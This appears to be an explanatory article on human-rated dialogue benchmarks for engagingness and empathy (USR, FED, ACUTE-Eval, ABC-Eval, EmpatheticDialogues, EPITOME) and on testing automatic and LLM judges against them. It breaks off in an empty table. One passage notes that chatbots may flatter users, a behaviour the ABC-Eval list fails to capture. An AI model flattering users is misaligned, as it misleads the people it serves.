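# Human-rated dialogue benchmarks for engagingness, empathy and persona consistency: how they are built and used to test chatbot evaluators

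## What a human-rated dialogue benchmark is

A human-rated dialogue benchmark is a fixed set of chatbot responses, or of whole conversations, together with the scores that people gave them. Researchers build these sets because casual conversation, unlike a task such as booking a flight, has no correct answer to check against. The usual way to judge it is to ask people whether the conversation was interesting, whether the chatbot responded fittingly to the user's feelings, and whether it stayed true to its assigned character. These people, called raters, may be experts, crowd workers hired online, or the users who had the conversation.

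Each item in a human-rated dialogue benchmark has three parts: the context (the conversation so far), the response (the next message), and the scores that several raters gave that response. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, include an example in their instructions to raters. One person asks another about the zodiac and wants to know their star. The other replies that their religion has no star, and asks the same question back. A possible response is that it is funny the Soviet Union sent a spacecraft to Venus. Mehri and Eskenazi give this response a 3 for naturalness, on a scale of 1 to 3, but a 1 for continuing the conversation, because it ignores everything that came before. A single overall score would hide that difference. In the benchmark itself, three raters scored each response. Researchers usually average such scores into one human score for each question raters answer, such as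 how natural the response is.

With enough items, researchers can compare chatbots directly. In *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019), two people judged each response to 150 conversation snippets. They found 93% of the human-written responses on topic, against 60% for a basic chatbot and 69% for one that also received a relevant fact to talk about. Adding the fact also lowered the share of comprehensible responses from 87% to 78%.

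Those figures don't measure the quality of a new chatbot, whose responses nobody has rated. Collecting new ratings is slow and expensive, so developers tend to save it for the finished model. While they are still choosing between designs, they rely on automatic evaluators, which are programs that score responses (many papers call them metrics). An evaluator may be a formula that counts shared words or, more recently, a large language model prompted to act as a judge. Researchers check an evaluator by running it on responses that people have already rated and seeing how closely its scores follow the human ones. This procedure, known as meta-evaluation, is the main use of these benchmarks. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, want evaluators to supplement human judgment, which they regard as far more accurate,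 and not to replace it.

### Where the conversations come from

A benchmark also needs contexts. In USR and GRADE, two benchmarks from 2020, these come from four corpora, which are large collections of conversations that people held or wrote.

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, by Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), describes PersonaChat, a corpus of 10,907 dialogues between paired crowd workers. Each worker received a persona of at least five short sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian", and each pair was asked to get to know each other. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, by Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), describes a 2018 chatbot competition that reused the corpus, with 1,015 new dialogues as a hidden test set.

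*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) presents EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of 24,850 conversations in which a speaker talks about a situation tied to one of 32 emotions and a listener responds. The listener sees neither the emotion label nor the speaker's written description of the situation, and has to infer the emotion from the messages alone.

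Topical-Chat has about 11,000 conversations, each at least 20 turns long, on eight broad topics such as fashion, politics and sports. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave each pair of workers reading material from Wikipedia, Reddit and the *Washington Post*. The two partners did not always get the same material.

DailyDialog is the only one of these datasets whose conversations were not produced for research. Li, Su and colleagues (2017) collected its 13,118 short dialogues, about eight turns each, from websites where learners practise English. Three experts then labelled every message for its intention (such as a question or a request) and its emotion.

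A human-rated dialogue benchmark is a set of chatbot responses that people have rated. To build one, researchers take contexts from a corpus of conversations, have chatbots respond to them, and ask people to rate the responses. The corpus itself doesn't supply these ratings. In DailyDialog, for example, the label "happiness" records what a message expresses, not whether it was a good thing to say. Topical-Chat comes closest, because the partners rated each other's messages from poor to excellent as they chatted, but people wrote all of those messages. Mehri and Eskenazi took 60 contexts each from Topical-Chat and PersonaChat and used dialogue researchers as raters. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE*, used contexts from DailyDialog, EmpatheticDialogues and ConvAI2, and had crowd workers rate coherence, meaning how well a response follows from its context.

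The shared names cause confusion. In a table of results, "PersonaChat" can mean the dataset of 10,907 dialogues or the set of 300 rated responses that Mehri and Eskenazi built from 60 of the dataset's contexts. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) avoids this by calling the rated set Persona-USR. Many studies need only the dialogues. For example, *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares simulated conversations with human ones from PersonaChat and Topical-Chat.

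### Correlation, and the three levels of scoring

Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, describe the standard test of an evaluator. For n responses, the human scores form one list, q₁ to qₙ, and the evaluator's scores form another, s₁ to sₙ. The correlation between the lists measures how good the evaluator is. Two kinds of correlation are common, and both range from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

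Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With q̄ and s̄ for the two averages, it is

r = Σ(q − q̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(q − q̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Spearman correlation looks only at the order. Rank the responses by each list, let d be the difference between a response's two ranks, and (if there are no ties) the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose people rank five responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and an evaluator ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6×4/(5×24) = 0.8. Now suppose the human scores were also 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the evaluator's ranks came from scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. Spearman is still 0.8, but Pearson is only about 0.61, because the 0.9 is far above the line that the other points roughly follow. When scores tie, which is common on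 a three-point scale, the usual method gives tied responses their average rank and computes Pearson on the ranks.

Neither measure changes if the evaluator adds a point to every score, so a high correlation doesn't mean that an evaluator's 4 represents the same quality as a rater's 4.

Each pair of scores can be for one response (turn level), one whole conversation (dialogue level) or one chatbot (system level). Dialogue-level scores suit qualities that a single message can't show, such as variety or recovering from a mistake. At system level, researchers average each chatbot's scores over many responses before they compute the correlation. Averaging smooths out the evaluator's errors on individual responses, but it leaves very few data points because each chatbot provides only one.

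### Why counting shared words fails

The first automatic evaluators for chatbots came from machine translation and summarization. They compare a response with a reference, a model answer written by a person. BLEU measures how many of the response's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. F-1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the response's words that occur in the reference and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the response.

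This is reasonable for translation, where good answers tend to resemble each other, but good replies in conversation often differ. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who tells an emergency operator about a break-in. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?" The operator could just as well ask "Was anything stolen?", which shares one word with the reference and gets an F-1 of 0.29, or say "I will send someone right away", which shares none and gets 0. "When was this film?" makes no sense here but would get 0.75.

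A dialogue context can have many good responses, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. These responses can differ in meaning as well as wording. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests seeing a movie. The reference response declines, while the chatbot's response accepts with enthusiasm. Both are fine, but BLEU gives the chatbot's response a score of 0, and even a program that compared meanings perfectly would find the two far apart.

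Liu and colleagues also tested how closely automatic scores match human ones. They took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from a corpus of technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, with five responses to each, and asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to score the responses from 1 to 5. They dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. The best word-overlap score on Twitter was a version of BLEU that uses single words and pairs. Its Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. Scores built on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors so that related words lie close together, had correlations of 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter and no significant correlation on Ubuntu. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95, so the human scores were consistent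 enough to judge the automatic ones against.

A hundred responses per corpus is a small sample, and the chatbots date from 2016, but the finding has held up. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) still reports weak correlations for BLEU and similar metrics, and *MPCEval* (2026) also criticizes such metrics for penalizing good responses that differ from the reference.

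Nonsense can also score well on word overlap. During the ConvAI2 competition, the organizers found that replying "i am you to do and your is like" to everything earned an F-1 of 19.6 (out of 100), just above the best entrant's 19.5. Mehri and Eskenazi ran a similar test on Topical-Chat with the ten most common tokens, ". i the , that a to it is of", and scored 25.6, which is 3.6 more than the chatbot trained by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues. These replies score something each time because almost any reference contains some common words.

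On the PersonaChat half of the USR ratings, F-1's turn-level correlation with overall quality is below 0.15, but its system-level Spearman correlation is exactly 1. That comparison covered only four "systems", three chatbots and a person writing fresh replies. Four systems have 24 possible orderings, so an evaluator that ranked them at random would get a perfect score one time in 24. I would put little weight on a system-level figure without knowing how many systems it covers.

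One fix is to collect more references. Gupta and colleagues had crowd workers write four extra responses for each of 6,740 DailyDialog contexts, and scored a chatbot's response against whichever reference it matched best. On 500 rated responses, this raised the Spearman correlation between the same version of BLEU and the ratings from 0.03 to 0.21. The correlation improved for every metric they tried, but never exceeded 0.3. Even five references cover only a small part of what a person might sensibly say.

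The other fix is to do without references. In Yeh and colleagues' notation, an ordinary evaluator computes its score from the context, the response and the reference, while a reference-free one uses only the context and the response. A reference-free evaluator doesn't penalize a response for differing from the reference, but it also has no example of a good answer, so its designers have to build in some other standard of quality. Whether that standard matches people's depends heavily on what the researchers asked their raters.

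## Asking whether a chatbot is engaging

A person might call a chatbot engaging because they enjoyed talking to it, would happily continue the conversation, or read one of its messages and found it interesting. Before collecting ratings, researchers have to decide exactly what to ask, whom to ask, and how much of the conversation the question covers.

In the ConvAI2 competition, Dinan and colleagues collected judgements from people who had just finished chatting. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) instead asked outside raters, who had not taken part in the chats, to compare two conversations and pick the better speaker. Mehri and Eskenazi, who had also built the USR benchmark, introduced a second one, FED, in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020). Their outside raters judged single responses and then whole conversations. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch,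 Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, which avoids the word "engaging" and has outside raters mark specific behaviours in each response.

| Source | Wording | Who answers | What they judge | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" | The person who chatted | Their own conversation | 1 to 4 |
| Li and colleagues | "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" | An outsider | Two conversations | One speaker or the other |
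| Mehri and Eskenazi | "Is the response engaging?" | An outsider | One response | No, somewhat, yes, not applicable |
| Finch and colleagues | "The response ignores what the user just said" | An outsider | One response | Present or absent |

Enjoying a short chat, wanting a long one, and finding a message written to somebody else engaging are three different things.

The names of the rated qualities are as unreliable as the questions. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, surveyed 20 papers on chatbots and found 21 names for qualities, 11 of which, including "engagingness", appeared in only one paper. Many of the names were synonyms. Papers also used the same name for different qualities. In one paper, "consistency" meant that a reply was fluent and grammatical, not that the chatbot avoided contradicting itself. Nine papers rated fluency, using four different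 scales that ranged from 0–2 to 1–10.

Finch and Choi reduced the list to eight qualities and kept engagingness among them. They define engaging responses as ones that "are engaging to user" and fulfil the user's goals for the conversation, which leaves the rater to decide what engaging means. A reader can therefore learn very little from an engagingness score of 3.1 without knowing the wording and the scale.

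### Asking the person who had the conversation

In the ConvAI2 competition, Dinan and colleagues paired crowd workers with each of the six chatbots in the final round. The worker and the chatbot each received a persona and chatted for four to six turns, and then the worker rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation. After 100 conversations per chatbot, Lost in Conversation won with 3.11 out of 4. Hugging Face, which had come first on every automatic measure, scored 2.68. Human partners scored 3.48.

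The organizers couldn't see why Hugging Face had lost, so two of them re-rated a sample of the conversations blind. Both were harsher than the crowd workers, with one giving Lost in Conversation an average of 2.71 compared with the workers' 3.29, but both still preferred Lost in Conversation to Hugging Face. A common complaint was that Hugging Face asked too many questions. It began a message with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, while people did so 12 times.

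The organizers threw out all the ratings from unpaid volunteers, who reached the chatbots through Facebook Messenger and Telegram, because they had no systematic way to separate careless conversations from serious ones. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the conversation 5 out of 5. Paid workers can be careless too, for instance by keeping their conversations very short, but *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports overcoming this problem with quality control.

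Even a careful enjoyment score doesn't show what was good or bad about a conversation. The 2017 edition of the competition had collected more detail by letting users vote single responses up or down and asking them to score quality, breadth and engagement separately at the end (*The RLLChatbot*, 2018).

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested 28 versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they repeated themselves, how many questions they asked, how specific their words were, and how closely their replies related to the other person's last message. More than 100 workers chatted with each version for six turns and then answered eight questions. One was ConvAI2's enjoyment question, and another was "Do you think this user is a bot or a human?", with four possible answers from "definitely a bot" to "definitely a human".

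Reducing repetition improved engagingness most. After adjustment for strict and lenient raters, a basic version of the chatbot that often repeated itself scored 2.29 for engagingness. Suppressing the repetition raised this to 2.82, and making the chatbot ask more questions as well raised it to 2.99, close to the 3.04 for human partners. On humanness, this best version scored only 2.35, against 3.35 for people. Workers enjoyed talking to it almost as much as to a person while mostly recognising it as a bot, so a humanness question can't replace an engagingness question. The near-tie with people is less impressive than it sounds, because strangers working through a scripted introduction didn't enjoy talking to each other very much either.

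The experiment also complicates the explanation for Hugging Face's defeat. Engagingness peaked when about 66% of the chatbot's messages contained a question, more than twice the human rate of 29%, and fell to 2.74 when nearly all of them did. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the exact peak is uncertain. Yet only 12% of the workers who talked to the version that always asked questions said it asked too many. People can enjoy a conversation less because of a fault they don't report when asked about it directly.

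This format is the natural choice for researchers who want to know what a chatbot is like to use, since outsiders are poor at guessing how a user felt. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations that users had rated from 1 to 5 in the Alexa Prize, a university chatbot competition, and had one expert rate them again. The expert's agreement with the users, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.13. It rose to 0.22 when Finch and Choi reduced the ratings to "low" and "high". They acknowledge that one expert is limited evidence. The result is still compatible with ConvAI2's, where the blind annotators agreed with the workers about which chatbot was better on average, because that takes much less agreement than matching the scores of individual conversations.

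The main weakness of the format is the rating scale, because one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that scores also depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different workers were online. This makes a new chatbot's score hard to compare with one published last year, so researchers usually have to rate the old chatbot again alongside the new one.

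Raters may also be scoring something other than the chatbot. See and colleagues expected the versions with rarer, more specific words to be more interesting, but interestingness scores rose only from 2.84 to 2.94 at best. The question was "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?", and the researchers suspected that workers were rating the task of getting acquainted, so they showed other workers pairs of finished conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. The version that had scored 2.94 won 75.5% of these comparisons against the version that had scored 2.84, and one with still rarer words won 84.1%.

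### Choosing between two conversations

Li and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general method, ACUTE-Eval. Researchers first collect conversations between people and each of two chatbots. They then show an outside worker one conversation from each chatbot, side by side, with the human messages in grey, and ask a single question that makes the worker choose between the two highlighted speakers. After many workers have chosen, the researchers use a binomial test to check whether the winner's lead is larger than chance would explain. To catch careless workers, each worker's first comparison is between a conversation of two people and one with a weak chatbot, and the researchers drop anyone who prefers the chatbot.

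They also tested 13 wordings to find the ones on which workers agreed most. "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?" produced 82.5% agreement, and the question about a long conversation produced 87.5%. Agreement varied more for interestingness, from 69.6% when workers chose the more boring speaker to 86.7% when they had to call one speaker interesting and the other boring.

These figures support the choice of wording only weakly. Li and colleagues collected about 20 answers per wording, so the gap between 82.5% and 87.5% is about one worker. For each task, all the answers also concerned the same hand-picked pair of conversations, in which one speaker was a chatbot that kept repeating itself. They also point out that agreement doesn't establish validity, because workers can all understand a question in the same way but not as the researcher meant it.

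Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) still reused the winning wording in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* to evaluate BlenderBot, a family of chatbots from Facebook. They also used a cheaper variant called self-chat, in which each chatbot plays both sides of the conversation and people only judge the result. They based some design decisions on self-chats and kept conversations with people for the final stage.

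Li and colleagues found that self-chats usually produced the same ranking of chatbots as conversations with people. The Hugging Face chatbot from ConvAI2 was an exception. When it talked with people, outside raters preferred it to a simple baseline in 55% of comparisons. When it talked to itself, it soon degenerated and raters preferred it in only 26%, so self-chat can reveal a weakness that doesn't appear when the chatbot's partner lacks it.

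The 75.5% and 84.1% figures leave some doubt about how much more sensitive comparisons are than scores. Li and colleagues could set their results beside published enjoyment scores for nine pairs of chatbots on PersonaChat. The scores showed a statistically significant difference in five pairs, comparisons of self-chats in all nine, and comparisons of conversations with people in only three. On a second task, in which the chatbots discussed topics from Wikipedia, comparisons of conversations with people showed a significant difference in eight of ten pairs, and scores in six.

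Comparisons work best for deciding between two versions of a chatbot, particularly when researchers can reuse existing conversations with one of them. They have two limits that scores don't. A chatbot that wins 70% of its comparisons may still be dull if its rival is even less engaging, and the number of pairings grows quickly as chatbots are added. Comparing seven chatbots and a human partner with one another takes 28 pairings.

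A comparison also measures only the quality that raters are asked about. In the study by See and colleagues, the version that won 84.1% of comparisons on interestingness scored lower on fluency and making sense than the version it beat, which the win rate alone doesn't show.

### One response or the whole conversation

FED shows how much ratings depend on the amount of conversation that raters judge. Mehri and Eskenazi took 124 existing conversations: 40 between a person and Google's chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and an older chatbot, Mitsuku, and 40 between two people, one of whom played the chatbot. Five crowd workers rated each conversation without knowing who or what was talking. They first judged three responses from the conversation on eight qualities, including whether each was interesting, engaging, relevant and fluent. Then they read the whole conversation and judged it on ten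 other qualities, such as coherence, depth, likeability and recovery from errors. Both parts ended with an overall score from 1 to 5.

On single responses, Meena scored higher than the humans on every quality, including 2.75 against 2.49 (out of 3) for being engaging and 4.19 against 3.85 overall. A benchmark made only of rated responses would therefore have ranked Meena above people. On whole conversations, the humans scored higher on every quality, with 4.60 overall against Meena's 4.11. The largest gap was in depth, where Meena scored 2.28 and the humans 2.78. Mehri and Eskenazi's explanation is that a less impressive response can lead to a better conversation. For example, "Really? What happened next?" may be the right thing to say.

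Raters asked about many qualities at once may not distinguish them. When Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression to predict a response's overall score from its eight other scores, "interesting" received the second-largest weight and "engaging" the smallest. If raters gave similar answers to these two questions, the regression couldn't reliably separate their effects, and "engaging" could have received a small weight even if engaging responses impressed people.

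The reported agreement also overstates how much the workers agreed. Individual ratings of "engaging" had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the average rating, but the researchers had first removed some of the ratings that disagreed. From each set of five, they dropped the rating furthest from the average if its distance was more than half the set's standard deviation. The furthest rating is always that far away unless all five are the same, so the rule removes a rating whenever the workers disagree at all.

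This format works well for building a benchmark, because the same conversations can test automatic evaluators on many qualities at both levels. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (2023) used FED this way. The format works less well for measuring enjoyment, since the workers never talked to the chatbots. One question asks them to judge whether a response would interest "the average person".

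### Which format separates which chatbots

Smith and colleagues ran five evaluation formats on the same chatbots. In two of them, a worker chatted with one chatbot, marking each response as it arrived and scoring the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. In a third, the worker saw a response from each of two chatbots at every turn, and the conversation continued with the one they picked. The last two were ACUTE-Eval with human conversations and with self-chats.

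They compared the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three variants: the same model without its minimum response length, a 90-million-parameter version, and a version trained only on Reddit posts, without purpose-made dialogues. The table below gives BlenderBot's win rate on the question of which partner the worker would prefer. For the two formats without direct comparisons, the researchers calculated an equivalent rate by repeatedly drawing ratings of each chatbot and checking which was higher.

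| BlenderBot against | Pick a response each turn | Pick a conversation | Pick a self-chat | Mark each response | Score the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| 90 million parameters | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Reddit training only | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

No format was best for every comparison. Picking a response at each turn was best at showing the weakness of the Reddit version, whose responses often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsense is easier to notice during a conversation than when reading it later. Side-by-side formats were best at detecting the difference in length, which is easy to see when two conversations are shown together. Conversation scores were slightly better than the other formats at distinguishing the large and small models, but no format found much of a difference.

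The 93% overstates the advantage of choosing turn by turn. It is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more turns than its rival, excluding the opening turn. The researchers chose this way of counting because it separated the chatbots most. Counting every turn equally gives 80%, still the highest figure in its row.

A high win rate can also come from a biased format. Smith and colleagues assumed that the full BlenderBot was the better chatbot and treated a larger lead as greater sensitivity. But if placing conversations side by side makes workers favour the longer one regardless of its content, the format will look sensitive because of that bias.

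Having workers choose the better response at each turn also has problems. BlenderBot won only 26% of first turns against its smaller version, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. The conversation also continues with whichever response the worker picks, so each chatbot replies to a mixture of both chatbots' messages. This makes it hard to notice that one of them would have repeated or contradicted itself in a conversation of its own.

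The formats also differ in how many labels and hours of work they need. For each pair of chatbots and each question, picking responses took 231 choices and 5.7 hours on average, and picking conversations took 324 choices and 6.0 hours. Rating one chatbot at a time took 4.4 hours per chatbot and covered all three of the study's questions (preference, humanness and interestingness) at once, with 411 marks on responses and 68 conversation scores. Comparing two chatbots on all three questions therefore took about 9 hours with ratings, 17 hours by picking responses and 18 hours by picking conversations.

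The savings come with noisier results. When the researchers divided the ratings into 45-minute blocks of work, the win rate from conversation scores varied by 14 to 16 percentage points between blocks, compared with 6 to 9 for self-chats.

BlenderBot dates from 2020, so its win rates are out of date, and the advice that Smith and colleagues drew from them may be too. Choosing turn by turn worked well when chatbots differed in whether their responses made sense, but two current chatbots are unlikely to differ in that way. They are probably more like the large and small BlenderBots, for which no format produced a win rate above 60% on preference.

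### Marking behaviours instead of giving scores

In all of these formats, raters give a verdict and decide for themselves what to base it on. In ABC-Eval, they instead mark whether each response shows specific behaviours. Finch and colleagues defined 16 of these, such as contradicting something the chatbot said earlier, repeating information, switching topic, or following up on the user's last message. A chatbot's result is the share of its responses that show each behaviour. Finding that a chatbot contradicts itself in 5% of its responses is easier to act on than a consistency score of 3.8.

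Simple labels still need careful preparation. In the first pilot, raters handled four to nine labels at once, and agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then split the work into smaller tasks of one to four related labels. Agreement rose to 0.49, partly because the second group included more graduate students, but it also rose among graduate students alone, from 0.39 to 0.50. In the final version, raters practised each task on three specially written conversations, received corrections, and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the last one.

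For the main study, 46 students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four chatbots and rated them. Trained outsiders then annotated every conversation for the 16 behaviours. They also rated eight qualities, including engagingness, in three standard ways: scoring each response, scoring the whole conversation, and choosing between two conversations.

Raters agreed more about most of the behaviours than about the scores or choices, and the behaviours together better explained how highly the students had rated the conversations. The behaviours also showed differences between chatbots that the broader questions did not. The rate of self-contradiction differed significantly in five of the six possible pairs of chatbots, while scores for consistency separated two pairs and choices between conversations separated one. For engagingness, scores for responses separated three pairs, scores for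 conversations two, and choices one.

Pairwise choices performed poorly, which seems to conflict with ACUTE-Eval's results, but the test was small. Finch and colleagues had only 32 comparisons for each pair of chatbots, and they cut the other formats to 32 conversations per chatbot to match. They also allowed raters to answer "neither", which ACUTE-Eval does not.

Labelling the final set of behaviours took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 19.9 for scoring every response, 4.4 for choosing between conversations and 2.8 for scoring a conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues recommend the quick whole-conversation score for overall quality, with behaviour labels added for the particular strengths and weaknesses a study examines.

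The 16 behaviour labels can't replace a question about engagingness, because none of them measures it. A chatbot could avoid every listed fault and still be tedious. The list also reflects the faults that researchers had noticed by about 2021, and it has no label for flattering the user or giving exhaustingly long answers. Reading some of a current chatbot's conversations before applying the list would show which labels are missing.

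## Asking whether a chatbot is empathetic

When Rashkin and colleagues released the EmpatheticDialogues corpus in 2018, they knew of no benchmark that tested whether a chatbot could converse with empathy, so they ran a human evaluation. Its results are out of date, but researchers still reuse its central question.

### The EmpatheticDialogues evaluation

To build the corpus, Rashkin and colleagues hired 810 crowd workers. Each worker picked an emotion word, such as "proud" or "afraid", wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way, and then took one turn as speaker and one as listener. To stop a few common emotions from dominating, the researchers made workers choose among the words that had been picked least often.

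In the evaluation, a chatbot took the listener's place. Crowd workers read its response and scored it from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") on three questions: whether it showed understanding of the speaker's feelings (empathy), whether it was appropriate and on topic (relevance), and whether its language was understandable and accurate (fluency). Each chatbot received at least 100 ratings.

All the chatbots were first trained on Reddit conversations. Some generated responses, while others picked them from an existing set. The table shows average scores before and after further training on EmpatheticDialogues, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1.

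| Listener | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes responses, Reddit training only | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Writes responses, further training | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Picks responses, Reddit training only | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.14 |
| Picks responses, further training | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
| Human | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

One speaker said someone had come to their door with a gun. The Reddit-trained chatbot replied "I'm not sure if you're joking or not", and the version with further training replied "Oh no! What did you do?"

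Much of the gain for the chatbots that picked responses came from letting them pick from what human listeners had written for the corpus. This change alone, without further training, raised the Reddit version's empathy score from 2.82 to 3.45. The best chatbot, a larger model of the same kind that also received an automatic guess at the conversation's topic, scored 4.03. A version that received a guess at the speaker's emotion instead scored 3.93, so there is no sign that identifying the emotion helped more than identifying the topic.

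It's also unclear how far the raters separated empathy from relevance, because every chatbot's average scores for the two were within 0.3 of each other. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) later had three experts answer nearly the same three questions. The answers to the different questions overlapped so much that the researchers doubted the value of asking all three.

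Human listeners received the highest ratings in 2018, but they no longer do. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compares responses to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Outside raters gave an average of 3.71 to responses by people with a psychology background, and 4.14 to 4.20 to those by three language models that are no longer current. The models' responses tend to follow a template, which is hard to notice in a single response. EmpatheticDialogues is now used mainly as a source of contexts, including for the GRADE data, whose raters judged coherence rather than empathy.

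### What the user felt, what a reader perceives, what the text contains

Rashkin and colleagues asked outside readers how empathetic the chatbot seemed. Other researchers ask the users themselves or count specific empathic acts in the text. The results of all three methods are called empathy ratings.

For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) had 109 office workers talk to language models about their own concerns and rate the empathy of each response and of the whole conversation. Across 695 conversations, a single poor response substantially lowered the rating of the whole conversation, an effect that averaging over responses could easily hide. When users explained their ratings, they often mentioned expectations they had never expressed in the conversation, which an outside rater could not have known about.

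Questionnaires for users can also measure more than empathy. The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, which *Watching AI Think* (2026) uses after each chat, includes the items "The chatbot considered my mental state" and "I trusted the chatbot". A user might trust a chatbot simply because its facts are usually right.

Outside readers can only guess how the other person felt. In one question of their study, Kumar and colleagues explicitly asked for such a guess: how far a response "would make the discloser feel understood".

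Counting acts avoids some of the guesswork. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, worked with clinical psychologists on a scheme called EPITOME, which looks for three acts:

- An emotional reaction expresses warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak because it only hints at the feeling, while "I feel really sad for you" is strong.
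- An interpretation communicates an understanding of the other person's feelings or experiences. "I understand how you feel" is weak, and "This must be terrifying" is strong because it names the feeling.
- An exploration asks about something the person hasn't mentioned. "What happened?" is weak because it would fit any message, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

Each act scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. Suppose someone writes "I am about to have an anxiety attack." Combining Sharma and colleagues' sample phrases gives two possible responses:

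| Response | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel really sad for you. Everything will be fine." | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "This must be terrifying. Are you feeling alone right now?" | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first response offers sympathy but shows no understanding of what an anxiety attack is like. The second shows that understanding and invites the person to say more, but it doesn't say how the responder feels, though a lenient coder might still give it a 1 for implied concern. A rater asked only "how empathetic is this?" could prefer either one, and readers couldn't tell why from the single score. "Try talking to friends" scores 0 on all three acts because advice doesn't count as empathy under this scheme, even if the person finds it useful.

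The scheme also doesn't measure whether a response is good for the person. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening of a set of Japanese dialogues between patients and supporters. In one example, a patient complains that a doctor doesn't care about their suffering, and the supporter replies, "I totally understand. You should really punch him." The first sentence of that reply would probably earn a point for weak interpretation.

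Other schemes divide empathy differently. *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020), for example, derives its categories from listeners' responses in EmpatheticDialogues. Language models can now do the coding too. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to apply EPITOME to 237 conversations with exercise-coaching chatbots, and compares the codes with users' self-reports.

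### How closely LLM judges match people

Kumar and colleagues tested language models as judges on 200 text conversations in which one speaker shared a problem and the other offered support. Three experts, crowd workers and three models answered a total of 21 questions, including EPITOME's three and those from EmpatheticDialogues. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes disagreements more when the two scores are further apart.

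Pairs of experts had a median kappa of 0.58 across the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, much higher than the crowd workers' 0.33. The comparison with the experts' own agreement slightly favored Gemini, because Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another individual expert but compared Gemini with the median of all three, which smooths out individual quirks.

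The judge did best on visible behaviour, with a kappa of 0.86 for whether the supporter encouraged their partner to elaborate. On the EmpatheticDialogues empathy question, its kappa was 0.35, while pairs of experts reached 0.51 to 0.62. It did worst on whether the supporter dismissed their partner's emotions, where its kappa was 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between experts, which is worrying in a judge meant to catch harmful responses.

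The supporter in all of those conversations was a person. Three studies from 2026 tested judges on dialogues written by language models. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to simulated users who grew more hostile as they defended questionable behaviour. She and colleagues (2026) had models write short exchanges between a patient and a supporter. In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated counselling sessions in the style of motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The table gives the correlations for empathy from each study and from Suh and colleagues, who compared a model's ratings with those of real users.

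| Study | Judge | Human raters | Dialogues | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
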